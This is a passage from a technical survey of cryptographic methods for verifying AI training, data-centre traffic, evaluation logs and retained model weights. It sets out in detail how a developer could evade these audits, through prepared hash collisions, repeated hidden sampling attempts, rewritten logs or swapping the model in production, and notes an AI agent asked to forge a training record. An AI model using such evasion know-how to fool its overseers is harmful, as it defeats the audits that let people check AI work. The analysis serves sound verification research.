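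AFTUNE added 11% to 28% to the time needed to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model, depending on block size. It also stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so a million would take roughly 90 to 150 terabytes. Choosing the right blocks to check mattered more than checking many. If a provider had poisoned 10% of the data, checking a random 20% of all blocks had a 36% chance of exposing the poisoning, while checking 10% of the blocks that take in the data had a 98% chance.

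How large a difference to permit is a judgement, and other schemes make it differently. *SciCheck* compares the gap between the two results with the distance the weights moved during the segment, so it permits only a small gap when the weights moved little. *TAO* (2025) first uses a Merkle tree to narrow a dispute to one operation and can then calculate how much rounding error that operation could produce if run honestly, which gives a limit that is harder to dispute than one based on past runs.

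### Fingerprints that tolerate small differences

At each training step, Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* hashes a projection instead of the full weights. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix to get a smaller set of numbers that serves as a fingerprint of the weights. An auditor who computes the projection from the same weights on a different chip may get different numbers because of rounding. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma therefore counted two projections as different only if they disagreed by more than about one part in 100,000.

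A simple sum illustrates what such a fingerprint can miss. The weights 2, 5 and 3 add up to 10, and so do 4, 3 and 3. Someone who knew only the sum would notice a change to any single weight, but not two changes that cancel out. Liu and Sharma prove more generally that if the projection keeps l numbers for each row of a weight matrix, a change that it misses must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

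The complete system combines several kinds of evidence, each with a different measure of strength:

| Part | What it establishes | What its strength depends on |
|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 digests | the exact contents of the records, data batches and released checkpoints | collision resistance, about 2^128 computations for 256 bits |
| Optimizer-state hash | that each step began with the optimizer state left by the previous one | secret random numbers; T rounds miss a swap with a chance of at most about 1 in 2^T |
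| Projection | that two sets of weights are nearly the same | how much a model can change without changing the projection |
| Replay | that a step followed the declared procedure | the share of steps replayed and what the replay compares |

The optimizer-state hash outputs 256 bits, but with 20 rounds the proven chance of missing a swap is about one in a million, much higher than the digest length suggests. That chance is acceptable only because the trainer does not know the random numbers and so cannot search for a collision in advance.

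The birthday bound is even less informative about the projection. It assumes that a digest behaves like a random draw, so an attacker can only try one input after another. A tolerant fingerprint has to give similar results for similar weights, so an attacker can see whether each attempt is closer to a match. Because the projection is a matrix multiplication, an attacker can also use ordinary algebra to find changes that leave it untouched, without any search. An auditor needs to know how differently a model can behave while its fingerprint still passes, and how likely a replay is to expose the change.

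The proven guarantee is weak against small changes of this kind. During a replay, the system compares the projection, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. Suppose a model has a billion weights, the projection keeps 200 numbers per row, and a hidden change alters 201 weights in one row. The chosen weight would be one of those 201 about once in five million replays. Such changes can still matter, so support for the fingerprint comes mainly from experiments.

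Liu and Sharma randomly changed the weights of a 100-million-parameter model and detected almost every change. They then tried to alter the model's behaviour on chosen texts while preserving its ordinary behaviour and fingerprint. In one version of this attack, they allowed only changes that should leave the projection untouched. The fingerprint still exposed every altered model they reported. This would have been impossible in exact arithmetic, which suggests that rounding made the changes detectable and that a more careful attacker might evade detection. In a separate test of changes to particular parts of the model, the undetected changes had almost no effect on its output.

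Liu and Sharma also asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a record, and it failed after eight hours. They describe this as minimal testing and have not commissioned a full professional security audit. Their mathematical proof assumes exact arithmetic. On models with more than 100 million parameters, they tested the system's speed but not its resistance to these attacks. The auditor also needs the starting weights, since a trainer could hide undeclared training in them. A regulator facing a company with a strong motive to cheat should therefore rely on the full BLAKE3 digests and on replays it controls, and use the fingerprint to decide where to look.

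### Proving the computation

With a zero-knowledge proof of the computation, the auditor would not need to re-run the training, but producing the proof is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would take one to three days to prove. This makes the method practical for a valuable fine-tuned model, but not for a large model trained from scratch.

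Rounding also causes problems for proof systems. Existing ones use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so the developer must first convert the model to a different number format. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. The final weights from the proved computation may not match the digest of the real checkpoint.

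One proposed system would prove the floating-point operations that the chips actually performed. During training, the developer would commit to Merkle roots of six arrays in every layer at every step. If an auditor challenged a step, the developer would repeat it and prove that randomly chosen entries were correct. If 1% of the entries were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the error with a probability of only about 10^−20, but an error in a handful of entries would usually go undetected.

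Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model and could be ready for a first deployment in about three years. They call the proof for backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights, the riskiest part of the plan. Nobody has yet produced such a proof, even for a language model with a million parameters.

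The design uses SHA-256 for records of network traffic and Poseidon, a hash function that takes little computation inside a proof, for the roots of the arrays. Cryptographers have studied Poseidon for far less time than SHA-256. A developer that could find Poseidon collisions could commit to one array and prove its claims about another, and the SHA-256 digests would not prevent this.

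## Hashing a data centre's network traffic: storage cost and guessable contents

A developer that hashes its own files decides which ones to register. Cankaya and colleagues propose removing that choice by hashing everything that enters or leaves an AI data centre. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, sits on every external link. The verifier receives only digests of the traffic, and the prover stores the traffic itself. Months later, the verifier can pick any digest and demand the data it was computed from.

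The prover then sends the data to a secure facility, which hashes it, compares the result with the digest and re-runs the declared computation to see whether it produces the same output. A prover that passes enough of these checks has shown that the data centre was busy with declared work and had little capacity left for anything else. Cankaya and colleagues designed only the device that captures the digests and have not yet built or tested it.

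The prover does not have to trust the verifier's equipment. A passive optical splitter, which divides a light signal in two, gives the prover a copy of every outgoing digest. The prover hashes its own record of the traffic and confirms that the verifier receives the correct digests and nothing else.

The taps hash only the contents of messages and ignore the headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators rarely keep headers for long, and that losing a single field would make a digest impossible to reproduce. Keeping the headers would roughly triple the verifier's storage. Cankaya estimates that taps on the outside links would add less than 0.01% to a data centre's upfront cost, and that taps on the internal links between machines, which carry far more traffic, would add 0.2% to 1.5%.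 The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found no published design for hashing a model's internal data as it moves between those machines.

### A year of digests

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, all answering users' requests. They assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, based on a figure of about 1,850 for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also assume the least efficient way of delivering the answers. Each token travels alone in a message of about 200 bytes, most of it formatting, and each message fills its own Ethernet frame, the basic unit of traffic on the network. The data centre therefore sends 2 × 10^8 frames a second, and the taps compute

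2 × 10^8 frames a second × 31,536,000 seconds = 6.3 × 10^15 digests a year.

The SHA-256 digests, at 32 bytes each, take up about 200 petabytes. The prover also has to keep another 1,260 petabytes of frames, with their formatting intact because the digests cover it. The frames would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At the early 2026 price of about €500 per drive, these would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Users' prompts add little, since each arrives as one block without separate formatting for every token.

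Hashing this much traffic is not difficult either. The data centre sends about 320 gigabits a second, and a programmable chip that costs about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using twelve SHA-3 circuits.

The verifier could save space by storing shorter digests. The table gives the storage and drive costs for a year's digests at four lengths. It also shows how many pairs of different frames would share a digest by accident, using the birthday formula q²/2^(n+1) with q = 6.3 × 10^15.

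| Digest length | Storage for one year | Cost of drives | Expected accidental collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 202 petabytes | €3.6 million | 2 × 10^−46 |
| 160 bits | 126 petabytes | €2.3 million | 1 × 10^−17 |
| 128 bits | 101 petabytes | €1.8 million | 6 × 10^−8 |
| 96 bits | 76 petabytes | €1.4 million | 250 |

Going from 256 to 128 bits would halve the verifier's storage and save €1.8 million. The prover's frames would take up as much space as before, so the total would fall by only 7%.

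### Accidental and deliberate collisions

With 128-bit digests, the chance of even one accidental collision in a year is about one in 17 million. With 96-bit digests, the verifier should expect about 250 collisions a year, but these would do almost no harm. They would involve about 500 frames, or one in 13 trillion, so a random check would almost never select one. If it did, the verifier could tell the two colliding frames apart by when their digests arrived.

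Deliberate collisions are a much greater danger than accidental ones. The verifier owns the tap, but the prover composes the traffic. Before sending forbidden data, the prover could search for a harmless message with the same digest, then present that message at the audit. Buchanan's figures suggest that finding one such pair would take a few days on a gaming computer at 96 bits and cost about $93,000 at 128 bits. A designer who considered only accidental collisions would think 128 bits ample, but a rich prover could defeat a digest of that length.

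Each collision would hide only one frame, which holds at most 1,500 bytes. With 128-bit digests, smuggling out a whole model this way would take hundreds of millions of collisions and cost far more than training the model. But a password or a short report fits in a single frame, and a shorter digest saves too little to justify even that risk.

### Hashing more frames together

Cankaya and colleagues suggest saving space by computing one digest for each group of frames. With 100 frames per group, a year of full-length digests would take up 2 petabytes, and the drives would cost about €36,000. This saves 99% of the storage without weakening the digest, whereas cutting each digest to 128 bits saves only half and makes collisions feasible to find.

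Grouping more frames under each digest makes each audit more work. In an example from the paper, each digest covers 150 frames, and two answers take up 120 and 70 frames. The first digest covers all of the first answer and the first 30 frames of the second. To answer a challenge, the prover has to know which parts of which answers went into the group, and the facility has to reproduce all of them. A single digest could cover a month of traffic, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computation.

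Grouping also makes a collision more valuable to the prover, because a single matching pair could let the prover replace every frame in the group. Keeping the digest at full length therefore matters more for larger groups.

In the working paper on checking AI agreements between rival states, Cankaya lists the best group size as an open question and notes that both sides would have to agree on a fixed rule. The paper's system ignores file boundaries to keep the taps simple. The prover may therefore supply labels stating, for example, which digests make up a particular answer. The labels help the verifier choose what to challenge, and the facility can confirm them when it opens the data.

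### How the verifier could guess the contents

The verifier may also be dishonest and try to learn what the traffic contained by hashing guesses. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so if each frame carried one token, a verifier that knew the formatting could hash every possible frame in under a second. It could then look up each token as its digest arrived.

Sending several tokens together makes guessing harder. Cankaya and colleagues consider a verifier with one specialised chip that runs at Bitcoin-mining speed for a month and computes 5.2 × 10^20 hashes. A sequence of n tokens has (2 × 10^5)^n possible values, so the chip can try all of them if n is no more than

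log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(2 × 10^5) ≈ 3.9.

A thousand chips would raise the limit only to 4.5 tokens, so five would be enough if the text were random. Real text is much more predictable. If only 1,000 tokens are likely at each point, the limit becomes log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(1,000), or about 7. Cankaya and colleagues therefore advise sending at least ten tokens together. One chip would need about 160 million years to try all 10^30 likely ten-token sequences. Users would see their answers appear in small bursts, and the data centre would send only a tenth as many frames.

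The assumed figure of 1,000 likely tokens is too high for some text, such as a standard refusal or a software licence. A verifier with a similar language model could try the most probable wording first. If only ten tokens were likely at each point, a sequence of ten would have 10^10 possibilities, which the chip could try in 50 microseconds. Hashing ten tokens at a time protects varied text well but stock phrases poorly. Putting 100 frames in each group is much safer, and Cankaya and colleagues consider the problem solved at that size. Even so, a verifier that already had a copy of a document could test whether the prover had sent it, however long it was.

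A longer digest would not make the contents harder to guess, because the number of guesses depends on the contents. The verifier needs one hash per guess whether the digest has 128 bits or 512. A very short digest would leave some doubt about which guess was right. With 64 bits, about 28 wrong guesses out of 5.2 × 10^20 would match by chance. But the prover could find false matches just as easily, so a digest that short would be worthless as a commitment.

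The prover can prevent the verifier from guessing a message's contents by including something the verifier cannot predict. In Cankaya and colleagues' format, each message carries an identifier and a timestamp, and they note that guessing fails if the verifier does not know these. A timestamp in whole seconds adds little protection, since the verifier sees when each digest arrives. A long random identifier or a salt works well. A 256-bit salt for every group of 100 frames would take up 2 petabytes a year, as much as the digests themselves. Provers might leave such fields out to save space, which would make short messages guessable again.

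Encryption has the same effect as a salt. If the traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the tap, the digest covers the encrypted version, and the verifier cannot test a guess without the key, which the prover keeps for the audit. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that commits to encrypted traffic from the start.

### How many records to check

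The verifier needs to open only a tiny share of the records. Using the same formula as for re-run training segments, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of records. This probability depends only on the number of checks and the share of false records, not on the size of the data centre.

However, 0.1% of a large data centre's traffic equals the output of 100 of the 100,000 chips running all year. Smaller violations would probably go unnoticed. Suppose a prover sends out a terabyte of undeclared data, enough for a large model, and each digest covers the same amount of traffic. The terabyte is less than a millionth of the year's traffic, so 3,200 checks spread over the year would have about one chance in 400 of finding any of it. If the verifier made 3,200 checks every day, the chance would rise to about 60%, because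 the terabyte is a much larger share of one day's traffic. Anyone who cites the 96% figure should therefore also say what period the checks cover.

The verifier needs so few checks that each one can use a lot of computation. In the working paper, Cankaya considers replacing the secure facility with zero-knowledge proofs. With the existing system zkLLM, one chip takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 30 chips could produce 3,200 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, out of a fleet of 200,000, could rule out a violation rate above 0.028% each day with 95% confidence. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to need ten times as much computation, but this estimate is extrapolated from much smaller models.

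### Faults and cheating

These probabilities assume that every failed check means the prover cheated, but faults cause some failures too. In the working paper, Cankaya counts missing data, or data that does not match its digest, as an outright failure by the prover. If the data matches but re-running the computation gives a different output, the prover may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the computers that check the data give different answers, and the facility releases no result in the meantime.

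Automatically counting missing data as a failed check is harsh when the records fill 45,000 hard drives. If 1% of the drives failed in a year and the prover had no second copy, 3,200 checks would find about 32 missing records, while misreporting at a rate of 0.1% would cause only about three failed checks. A second copy of all the records, like the spare copies suggested earlier for checkpoints, would make such losses rare but cost another €22.5 million.

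The facility could identify single-bit faults directly. If a stored 200-byte frame does not match its digest, the facility can flip each of the frame's 1,600 bits in turn and hash the result. If one version matches, the prover had kept the right frame and a single bit had changed. The same test on a group of 100 frames takes 160,000 hashes, which is still quick. It would be impractical for a 100-gigabyte checkpoint, which has 800 billion bits and would take far longer to hash each time.

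The prover can also easily catch errors in the tap early, because it recomputes every digest from its own copy of the traffic. The agreement could give the prover a few days to object to a digest, after which the prover could no longer blame the tap for a mismatch.

Some unexplained faults will remain. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on an acceptable rate, but tolerating faults makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose that 0.1% of checks fail innocently and a cheating prover adds another 0.1%. In 3,200 checks, the verifier would expect about three failures from an honest prover and six from a cheating one. If it tolerated up to five, it would wrongly accuse an honest prover about 10% of the time and miss a cheating one about 38% of the time. With ten times as many checks and a limit of 47 failures, both error rates would be about 2% or lower, but reducing innocent faults would probably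 take less work than running the extra checks.

In an online reply to Cankaya, one reader objected that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. The reader said the proposal was least specific about how to tell whether a failure came from error or malice. The objection mainly concerned the AI agents that would judge whether the data centre's work broke the rules. These agents would probably raise many more false alarms than a comparison of digests would. With a second copy of every record, the two sides could set the acceptable rate of failed matches close to zero. Setting it that low for re-run computations would require the facility to reproduce the data centre's rounding exactly.

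Cankaya does not specify what an investigation would involve, calling this partly a political question. Cankaya also asks what procedure could apply the lessons of chemical, biological and nuclear inspections to computing.

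## Evaluation records: hash chains, random draws and what a deadline adds

Developers usually write their own evaluation logs. A log might record the question, answer, score and date for each test of a model. It grows over months, and an entry that looked harmless when it was written may later embarrass the developer, so an auditor needs to know that nobody has gone back and edited it. If the developer shows only part of the log, the auditor also needs to know that this part is typical of the rest.

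### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the digest of each entry also covers the digest of the entry before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, starts with a string of zeros, ℓ₀, and computes for each entry eⱼ

ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ).

The final digest commits to the whole log. Altering entry 400 of 1,000 changes digest 400 and every digest after it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a short program that replays a SHA-256 chain of this kind and reports the position of the first mismatch.

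Kao proves that anyone who can produce two different logs with the same final digest has found a collision. The collision can be found by working backward from the final digests, which are equal. If the inputs that produced them differ, those inputs are the collision. If the inputs are the same, the last entries match and so do the digests before them, so the search moves back one entry and repeats the comparison. If the logs are the same length, they must differ somewhere, so the search eventually reaches two different inputs with the same digest. If one log is longer, the search may instead reach the start of the shorter one, which means that an entry in the longer log hashes to all zeros. Kao's proof counts this as a collision too, although it is strictly a preimage of the zero string, which is even harder to find.

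A developer that wrote an honest log and later wants to change an entry needs a second preimage. Finding one takes less work in a long log, because the altered chain can rejoin the original at any later entry. With a million later entries, the attack on a SHA-256 chain would take about 2^236 computations instead of 2^256. A developer that prepared two versions of an entry before adding it needs only a collision, and could then swap them without changing any later entry.

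### Keeping the final digest out of the developer's hands

A hash chain offers no protection if the developer holds the only copy. *AuditWeave* (2026), a system for recording AI-assisted work, acknowledges that whoever controls the storage could change an entry and recompute everything after it. An ordinary computer can do this for a million entries in a few seconds at most. Signing the entries does not help, because the developer can sign the new ones with the same key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs that operators run themselves.

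Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-CaseVerify*, tested a program that checks records exchanged between AI agents at different organisations. They altered a valid set of records in 13 ways, and the program rejected every altered version. But the program compares the records with a Merkle root saved earlier, so they warn that its verdict means nothing if the suspect controls that root.

The developer therefore has to give its latest digest to an outsider from time to time. After each handover, it can rewrite only the entries it adds later. A timestamping authority is the simplest outsider to use. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the authority signs the digest together with the current time and never sees the log. In the European Union, a timestamp from an officially qualified provider carries a legal presumption of integrity, according to *Mandato* (2026).

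The auditor still has to trust the authority's honesty and its clock. In 2001, *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* proposed that each timestamping service regularly submit a digest of its own timestamps to a more widely trusted service. In its example, a person who trusts the first service can tell to within a second when it received a document, while a person who trusts only the more widely trusted one can tell the month.

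A public append-only log requires less trust in a single operator. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. Its operators put the entries in a Merkle tree and publish the root. They can prove that the tree includes a given entry, and that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so a deletion would be detectable. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log for evaluation records. An operator could still show different trees to different people. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) suggests that auditors compare the roots they receive, and that developers register with several logs.

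OpenTimestamps instead gathers many people's digests into a Merkle tree and puts the root in a Bitcoin transaction. *Witnessd* (2026) points out that anyone who disputed the date would have to allege that miners had colluded. However, Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes, and a block's stated time can be wrong by an hour or more. That is accurate enough for a daily record but not for a deadline of a few seconds.

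Outside timestamps cannot reveal an event that the developer never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors AI agents' logs on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can hold only for actions that pass through its software. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that completeness requires a second record that the agent does not write. Zhao's example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor compares the agent's log with the log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. For an evaluation log, the second record could be the data centre's own list of the jobs it ran.

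Kamimura offers a partial remedy for requests that an AI system refuses. The system logs each request before its safety check begins and later logs exactly one outcome (a refusal, an output or an error), so a missing outcome is easy to spot. A developer could likewise register the start of each evaluation before any score exists, to make it harder to drop a run that went badly. Kamimura concedes that a request the system never logs leaves no trace.

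### NoCherry

An unaltered log can still mislead if the developer chooses which part to show. Many organisations keep AI benchmarks private to keep the questions out of training data, but outsiders then cannot judge the questions' quality. The holder could disclose a sample, but would be tempted to pick the best items. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents NoCherry, a protocol in which the holder commits to the whole set before a public random value determines the sample.

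The value comes from drand, a network whose members jointly publish a new one every three seconds. Each publication is called a round. The procedure is as follows:

1. The holder computes the SHA-256 digest hᵢ of each item and then a salted digest cᵢ = SHA-256(tag ‖ sᵢ ‖ hᵢ), where sᵢ is a secret 256-bit salt and the tag is a fixed label.
2. It lists the salted digests, states what share of the items it will reveal and adds the number a of the current drand round, called the anchor. It signs this commitment and sends it to several independent servers.
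3. Each server notes when the commitment arrives and rejects it if the timing is wrong.
4. When round a + 2 appears, each server combines its random value with the digest of the commitment to work out which items the holder must reveal. It then signs a receipt.
5. The holder reveals those items and their salts. Anyone can check them against the receipts without contacting a server, and a missing item should count as a failure.

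If T(r) is the scheduled time of round r and t is the server's registration time, the server accepts a commitment only if

T(a) ≤ t + 1 second and T(a + 2) > t + 1 second.

The first condition stops the holder from naming a round far in the future. The second ensures that nobody yet knows the value that will determine the sample. Together they give a six-second window, from one second before round a to one second before round a + 2. A holder that signs during round a has two to five seconds to reach every server.

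The anchor keeps the servers on the same round. Without it, if one server received a commitment before a new round began and another received it after, they would use different values and select different items. Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three local servers and the live drand network, spreading the arrival times by up to three seconds. Without an anchor, the servers used different rounds in 211 of 420 trials.

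In 630 trials with an anchor, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions and never disagreed about the round. Karamuk and colleagues caused many of the rejections intentionally by delaying two-thirds of the trials by one to six seconds. The servers accepted 70% of prompt submissions when the holder's software chose the anchor using the latest round reported by a public relay, which was often out of date, and 97% when the software also consulted its own clock. All three servers ran in one place, so the trials do not show how often a holder could reach servers on different continents in time.

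The protocol adds little work. Once the holder has hashed the items, committing to 100,000 of them takes a fifth of a second on a laptop, and the commitment takes up less than 7 megabytes.

Karamuk and colleagues assume that nobody can break SHA-256 or forge the signatures, and that the keyed hash used for the selection behaves like a random function. They also assume that fewer than the threshold number of drand members collude, since a group that reached the threshold could predict the values. At least one of the servers the auditor relies on must report registration times honestly, with a clock accurate to within a second. A dishonest server could accept a commitment after the draw and backdate it, and its receipt would not reveal this. The auditor therefore names the required servers in advance and demands a receipt from each, so that the holder would have to corrupt all of them.

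Karamuk and colleagues consider only a holder that replaces an item after the commitment in their security argument, but their assumption about SHA-256 also rules out a collision prepared in advance. With 128-bit item digests, a rich holder could prepare good and bad versions of an item with the same digest and reveal the good one whenever the draw selected that item. Even a fair random draw would then not expose the bad version.

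NoCherry also cannot show that the holder committed to every item. A holder could leave its worst items off the list, and the auditor would need other evidence to notice.

### Repeated attempts and the naming rule

Suppose that ten of a benchmark's 1,000 items are bad and the draw selects 100. The sample includes at least one bad item with probability

P = 1 − C(990, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 0.65,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The holder therefore escapes with probability 0.35. But it could register five versions of the same list, each with different salts or in a different order, and get five independent draws. If it shows the auditor only the most favourable one, it is caught only when all five samples include a bad item. Its chance of escape is then

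1 − P^5 ≈ 0.88.

With 50 bad items, the holder escapes 0.45% of the time with a single attempt and 2.2% of the time with five. About 150 attempts would give it an even chance, and it could register all of them within the same six seconds. A longer digest would not help, because every one of these commitments is genuine.

Repeated attempts also undermine deterrence. Karamuk and colleagues consider a holder with one bad item and a 10% chance of being caught. A penalty of at least nine times the gain from cheating is enough to deter the holder. With five hidden attempts, the chance of being caught falls to one in 100,000, and the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

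NoCherry addresses this by giving each audit a name made up of the holder's public key, a series title and a number within that series. Each server is supposed to register only one commitment under each name. The auditor fixes the name and the required servers beforehand. If even one of those servers follows the rule, at most one commitment can have receipts from all of them.

The holder might still try to abandon a bad draw. Once the random value appears and it learns which items were selected, it could claim that a server had failed and ask to start again under a new name. This claim would be believable because some submissions in the trials did fail to reach all three servers. The auditor must therefore ask every required server what it registered under the old name. If any server has a commitment signed by the holder, the holder must complete the audit using that commitment or fail. The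 auditor should accept a new name only if every server replies and none lists the old one. An honest holder can therefore fail because of one faulty server, but this seems acceptable when the alternative is unlimited retries.

The rule does not stop a holder from using a new key or a name the auditor did not choose. Karamuk and colleagues leave this problem to whoever runs the audit. They designed NoCherry for a video benchmark in which each invited institution has one known identity.

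### What a commitment window does to a collision search

NoCherry's six-second window limits when a holder can register, but not when the holder can search for a collision. The anchor is only a round number, and drand's schedule is public. A holder could look up the number of a round months away, use that time to prepare two items with the same digest, and register on time. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor does not prove when the holder signed. They suggest signing the anchor round's random value as well as its number, which would prove that the signature came after the value appeared.

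That would date the signature, but two items prepared a year earlier would still have matching digests. To limit the search for such pairs to the window, the holder must hash each item together with a value that nobody could have known before the window opened. The value must come before the file's contents, because functions such as SHA-256 process a file block by block, and two files that already collide can still collide when the same value is added to the end of both. It must also be hashed with the file itself, because adding it to a finished digest would preserve any earlier collision.

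With such a value in place, the birthday formula gives the chance of finding a collision before the deadline. Karamuk and colleagues do not make this calculation, which is plain arithmetic. At 200 trillion hashes a second, the Bitcoin chip used as a benchmark throughout computes q = 1.2 × 10^15 hashes in six seconds. The chance of a collision is

- almost 1 for a 96-bit digest,
- about 2 × 10^−9 for a 128-bit digest, and
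- about 6 × 10^−48 for a 256-bit digest.

The six-second window makes the biggest difference at 128 bits. One chip can find a collision in about 32 hours without a deadline, but a developer would need about 18,000 chips working at once for an even chance of finding one within the window, and 10 to 100 times as many if longer inputs slowed the hashing. Six seconds is long enough to find a collision at 96 bits, while at 256 bits the search is infeasible even without a deadline.

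A developer that can choose when to register could search for a collision during every six-second window for a year and register only if it found one. At 128 bits, one chip would have about a 1% chance of finding a collision in that year, and a thousand chips would almost certainly find one. The deadline should therefore follow an event whose time the developer does not control, such as a request from the auditor.

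Large files make short windows difficult because the developer cannot start hashing before the random value appears. The hashing program used by Karamuk and colleagues processes 400 mebibytes a second, so a 100-gigabyte checkpoint would take about four minutes. The developer would need either a longer window or a way to hash many chunks in parallel, with the random value at the start of each chunk.

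A developer can use a collision to replace the file only if it finds the collision before registering the digest. After that, it would need to find a second preimage.

### Verifiable delay functions

A deadline limits how much time a developer had, while a verifiable delay function shows that at least a certain amount of time has passed. Computing the function takes a long series of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed it up. The result is quick to check. According to *Proof of All* (2019), cryptographers experimented with similar puzzles for years before formally defining these functions in 2018. In *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, 2026), a million steps took seven seconds to compute and about 12 milliseconds to check on an Apple computer.

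*Witnessd* uses outside timestamps and also runs a delay function between the checkpoints of a log. To replace a year of entries, a developer would have to repeat a year of sequential computation, which would take somewhat less time on a faster machine. This would discourage a late rewrite, but it would not stop a developer that ran an honest log and a false one side by side from the first day.

A delay function needs an unpredictable input for the same reason that a collision deadline does. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova show that if the input depends only on the developer's message, the developer can finish the computation early and keep the result until it is useful. A timestamp added later shows only when the developer published the result. They therefore include a fresh public value in the input and have independent witnesses record when that value appeared and when the result arrived.

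### Published deadlines for AI records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but it sets no deadline for registering a digest. Zhao gives the starting dates as December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Two technical standards on logging should eventually add detail. Neither was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

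Some more specific rules appear in Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. A draft expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it.

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes that an independent custodian keep a chained log of an AI agent's important actions. The custodian must reject any record that the agent's operator captured more than 300 seconds before submitting it. The operator supplies the capture time, so the rule catches late submissions only if the operator reports that time honestly. The draft expired in October 2026.

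*A SCITT Profile for Verifiable Audit Trails in Algorithmic Trading* (Kamimura, 2026) sets intervals of a day, an hour or a minute for AI trading systems to register a Merkle root with an outside service, depending on the level of assurance. Registration is optional under the protocol but required for certification. Kamimura's draft on refusals gives non-binding advice to register daily for voluntary transparency, within minutes for regulated systems and within seconds for the highest assurance.

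*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) deals more with the order of events. If an agent's software blocks an action or refers it to a person, the software must write the record before the action could have taken place. The draft forbids backdating but only recommends outside timestamps, and only for agents at the two highest of its five trust levels.

These drafts all cover what AI systems do in use, and none sets a deadline for registering checkpoints or benchmark results. The table below applies similar intervals to a single mining chip, assuming that every record begins with a random value published at the start of the interval.

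| Time allowed | Chance of a collision, 128 bits | 160 bits | 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2 × 10^−9 | 5 × 10^−19 | 6 × 10^−48 |
| 1 minute | 2 × 10^−7 | 5 × 10^−17 | 6 × 10^−46 |
| 300 seconds | 5 × 10^−6 | 1 × 10^−15 | 2 × 10^−44 |
| 1 hour | 8 × 10^−4 | 2 × 10^−13 | 2 × 10^−42 |
| 1 day | 0.36 | 1 × 10^−10 | 1 × 10^−39 |

A thousand chips would multiply the small probabilities by a million. The chips would almost certainly find a 128-bit collision within 300 seconds, and would have about one chance in 10,000 of finding a 160-bit collision within a day.

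None of the timing rules in these drafts requires such a value. Sharif recommends that records at higher trust levels include a random number to prevent replays, but the software that writes the record may generate it. A developer could therefore meet even the strictest deadline with a collision prepared long before. With SHA-256, finding a collision is computationally infeasible anyway, and the practical benefit of prompt registration is that it gives the developer less time to rewrite its latest entries.

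## Registered model files: linking a digest to the model in use

A 2026 proposal would have AI developers prove at regular intervals that they still hold the weights of retired models. Each proof would show that the developer has the file whose digest it registered when it archived the model. The proposal concedes that a developer could register and keep a file of zeros instead of the weights. Every later proof would succeed, and the developer would not have to store the file, because a program can produce zeros on demand.

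A customer of an AI service sees only its answers, and a registered digest does not show which file produced them. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, warn that an auditor could correctly certify one model while the provider puts another into production. A provider can deceive an auditor this way without finding a collision or a second preimage.

### Proving that a retired model still exists

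In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models deployed for significant internal use from that date on. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3 was retired on January 5, 2026, and was the first model to go through the full retirement process.

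The commitment does not mention a digest or an outside check, so the public has to take Anthropic's word. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the 2026 proposal estimates that keeping a multi-terabyte model for thirty years, with spare copies, would cost about $10,000.

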